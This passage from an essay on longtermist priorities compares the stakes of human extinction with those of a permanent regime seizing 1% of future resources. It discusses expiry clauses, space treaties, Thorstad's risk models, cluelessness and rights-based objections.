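Temporary agreements aim to keep a seizure from becoming permanent. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, and MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. The deadline could be a date or, because AI might cause a great deal of change in one year, a certain amount of computation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

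A treaty that gave a regime 1% of space for 20 years would let everyone else reconsider when it expired. But if star systems are easy to defend, the regime could ignore the deadline, so the treaty would have to come up for renewal before anyone left the solar system. Expiry dates could raise or lower existential risk. They make it harder to lock in a terrible world government, but a ban on bioweapons should not lapse because one country refuses to renew it.

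Limits on claims in space are the most specific of these proposals to partial seizures. Countries could require international approval for any journey beyond the solar system, or agree on restrictions that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Forethought thinks people could add such a clause to a new law without much resistance, because the relevant officials consider rapid settlement too unlikely to discuss. The limits would do almost nothing about pandemics, though they might prevent one country from using the Sun's energy to dominate all the others, which could be an existential catastrophe. But if the signatories could not stop a regime from breaking the rules, they would only be holding themselves back.

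Distributing control of advanced AI mostly reduces the danger that one group takes everything. Governments could buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch oversee it. Germany and Japan, which already have chip factories or are building them, could add factories for the most advanced chips, so that no single country controlled the supply. But a world with many powers is more likely to include a bad one, so distribution may make a small seizure more likely. It could still do more good than harm. Suppose it cut the chance of a global dictatorship that wasted all resources by two percentage points, but guaranteed that some regime would waste 1% of them. The gain would be about twice the loss. Distribution also makes it harder to delay advanced AI, because a country can pause safely only if it is well ahead.

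Protecting democratic checks can help with both problems. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and companies could restrict even their senior executives' access to the most dangerous capabilities. In a country that leads in AI, these measures would mainly prevent a takeover of much more than 1% of resources. In a middle-sized democracy, they would prevent the kind of regime that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. For people who already live under an autocracy, Forethought proposes communication tools that work despite AI censorship.

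### How far the two goals overlap

Since several of these actions serve both goals, someone who follows Maxipok may do much of what its critics want. Suppose that safeguards against AI coups cut the chance of a worthless global dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of a regime that permanently wastes 1% of resources by five points. The first effect is worth 0.1% of the future's value and the second 0.05%. A follower of Maxipok would overlook the second effect, a third of the total benefit, but would probably support the safeguards anyway. They would overlook the entire benefit of a space treaty that had only the second effect.

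Some people think cases like the treaty are rare. In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva argued that few projects predictably serve only one of the two goals, and that publicly trading off extinction against other losses alienates potential allies. A post collected in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* similarly concluded that activities with mixed purposes offer the most leverage. If so, the disagreement about Maxipok matters in practice mainly for a short list of projects, such as expiry clauses and rules for space. These are also the projects that people concerned only with existential risk are least likely to fund.

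The same overlap made it hard to interpret a week-long debate on the forum from 17 to 23 March 2025. The organisers asked whether the next person or dollar is better used to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. They defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, so if AI killed every human and then built a civilisation, that could count as survival. MacAskill therefore pointed out that most work on AI safety counted as improving the future. He put the chance of reaching a point of no return for total extinction this century at about 1–5%, much lower than common estimates of existential risk.

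*Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote as a picture. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because some participants openly voted on their own definition of extinction. The reasons participants gave are more informative. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a voter posting as Buck thought that making good futures better was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable, and others gave the same reason for their votes. Derek Shiller replied, in effect, that this work is neglected, since few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user objected that nearly every political movement is trying to do that. The statement put to the vote covered every way of improving the future, so a vote for improvement does not show support for working on a 1% seizure.

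### Whether the threshold excludes enough

A threshold of 0.1% may let in too many problems to help anyone set priorities. If the effects of grand challenges added up, as many as a thousand problems could each account for 0.1% of the difference between extinction and an ideal civilisation. Bostrom had the same worry about Beckstead's broader principle.

Defenders can reply that the threshold is only a filter. People can use it to identify problems large enough to consider, then rank those by how much an extra dollar would achieve. This is reasonable, but the filter is hard to apply here. Depending on the assumptions, the loss from a permanent 1% seizure ranges from about 0.01% to over 1% of an ideal future, so nobody can say with confidence whether it meets the threshold. The threshold is more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to fund. A few months of research could show whether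 a proposed space treaty has any chance of working, and that would probably affect the treaty's priority more than a better estimate of the problem's scale.

### Agreement between rivals

People with very different values can agree to avoid extinction, but they find it harder to agree on who should control the future. MacAskill accepts that a broader coalition will support work against extinction. That support makes the work more tractable, but it also makes the alternatives more neglected, and he thinks the second effect is stronger.

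Rivals may also be able to agree on a procedure without agreeing on values. A temporary ban on claims in space favours no ideology, and a government that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to sign. Forethought adds that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The two are equally good for a government that values every extra slice as much as the last, so this argument works best on governments that would be satisfied with less than everything. A neutral procedure also protects every signatory, including a totalitarian one. Autocrats might sign a rule against taking space by force, but not one that requires them to give up their share.

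Tremlett raised a related concern during the debate week. He is uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because people a century ago would have approved of visions of the future that seem bad to him now. This is a serious objection to promoting one's own values, but it has less force against stopping a permanent seizure, because the regime would be the one imposing its values on later generations.

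### Cluelessness

Even people who agree on values may not know whether an action will help, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the example of a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent. The government might also have been a bad one.

Efforts against a partial seizure could easily backfire. Export controls might shrink an autocracy's share, or they might start an arms race that increases the risk of war. Even if a regime collapses, someone worse may take its territory. A policy with a 55% chance of adding 0.1% to the value of the future and a 45% chance of removing the same amount has an expected benefit of only 0.01%. If we can't justify putting the chance that it helps at 55% rather than 45%, we don't know whether to support it.

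Longtermists have often hoped that work on extinction avoids this problem, because people can identify the present dangers and extinction is clearly bad. Thorstad doubts this. He argues that earlier calculations of the value of reducing existential risk left out at least three important considerations, and that there are probably others nobody has noticed. Several voters in the debate were also unsure whether the future will be good. If it will contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction makes things worse, whereas stopping a cruel regime would still make things better, provided the attempt worked. So it is clearer that we should want the regime to fail than that we should want civilisation to continue, but it is less clear how to stop the regime than how to prevent extinction.

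### If the risk of extinction stays high

Thorstad also challenges the size of the stakes. In *High risk, low reward*, he analyses a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like ours if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. High risk makes the future less valuable because humanity probably won't survive to enjoy most of it. Thorstad also shows that cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the initial risk. Halving it is therefore worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

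The model covers only extinction, but it extends easily to a regime that destroys 1% of the value of every century and never falls.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from preventing a certain 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.5v | 0.04v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.5v | 0.49v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.5v | 9.99v |

High continuing risk therefore lowers the stakes of both extinction and seizure. At any level of risk, the regime destroys one hundredth of what extinction would, but which action is worth more depends on how high the risk is. When risk is 20%, halving it for one century is worth more than twelve times as much as preventing the seizure. When risk is 0.1%, preventing the seizure is worth about twenty times as much as halving the risk, because there is little risk left to remove and the regime would spoil a much larger future.

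A chance that the regime will collapse reduces its importance in the same way. If that chance is 1% per century, the gain in the bottom row falls from 9.99v to about 0.9v.

The usual answer to Thorstad is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the future is worth about 800v. Halving this century's risk then adds 100v, and preventing the seizure adds 8v. Both problems have large stakes again, but reducing extinction risk is worth more. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. He also points out that Bostrom's billion-year future depends on very optimistic assumptions about risk. Humanity would have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long only if extinction risk averaged less than about two in a million per century.

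Faster growth would make the loss somewhat larger. If the value of each century rises by a fixed amount, the future at 20% risk is worth 20v instead of 4v, and 1% of it is 0.2v. But a smaller population would make the loss smaller. Thorstad cites demographers who project that, if birth rates settle at a low level, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. One percent of that is 200 to 300 million people. Their oppression would be a terrible injustice, but caring about it doesn't require a theory about the far future.

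### Counting only the people who will exist anyway

To someone who cares only about the next few decades, the 1% regime is mainly a threat to people alive today. If its share of humanity matches its share of resources, it rules about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Whether the regime is permanent hardly matters to this person, because one that lasts 30 years does as much harm in those years as one that lasts forever.

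On this view, preventing the regime has to compete with ordinary charity. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives, or six million years of life over the next 30 years. If life under the regime is half as good as life outside it, 30 years of its rule over 80 million people would be equivalent to losing 1.2 billion years of life. A billion dollars spent on prevention would therefore have to lower the chance of a seizure of power by half a percentage point to do as much good. A successful campaign against AI-assisted coups might achieve this, but MacAskill's proposals are too undeveloped for anyone to know. About 26 million people already live under a similar regime in North Korea, and someone with a short time horizon has as much reason to help them as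 to prevent such a regime elsewhere.

Other people care about the distant future but see no value in creating happy people for their own sake. In Tremlett's symposium, the researcher Michael St Jules defended such a view. Extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but on his view the absence of future people would not be a further loss. If civilisation continues, however, how those people live matters a great deal. On Bostrom's estimate of future lives, a permanent 1% regime would rule 12,500 times as many people as extinction would kill today. For someone with this view, the regime could easily be a more important problem than extinction.

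MacAskill objected that almost anything we do now changes who is born later, so we can't make particular future people better off than they would have been. St Jules replied that it can still be better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one, even if it isn't better for either to exist than for nobody to exist. St Jules's view seems the more natural way to care about future people, because without it nobody could object on their behalf to leaving them in a prison state.

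### Rights and justice

People who reject expected value can object to the regime without adding up gains and losses. A prisoner has a claim against torture, and the claim doesn't weaken because 99% of civilisation is doing well. Suppose that tolerating the regime made everyone else's resources 2% more productive. Even if the regime wasted its whole share, total value would rise by about 1%, so someone who cared only about the total would tolerate it. Someone who believes in rights could still refuse, because benefits to other people don't cancel the wrong to the prisoner.

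On such a view, the regime's share of resources matters less than how it treats its subjects. If 1% of humanity lives under the regime, 1% of all resources is a proportional share, and outsiders may have no complaint about it. The injustice is that the rulers control what should belong to their people. If the regime held millions of empty galaxies, it would oppress nobody there, but others could fairly object that it had taken unowned resources without their consent.

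Permanence is also wrong because a regime that can never fall denies every later generation the chance to choose its own government. Each generation has this complaint regardless of how many other generations there are. Jefferson similarly wanted laws to expire because he thought that the earth belongs to the living.

None of this makes the regime a higher priority than extinction, because someone who released an engineered pandemic would violate the rights of everyone alive. Rights also rule out some ways of stopping the regime, such as a war that killed many of its subjects. They are clearer about what other governments must not do. A government that respects rights should not sell the regime surveillance systems, and it has a strong reason not to sign a treaty that guarantees the regime's rule. If dividing space peacefully required such a treaty, people who want the best total outcome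 might sign it, while people who put rights first might refuse.
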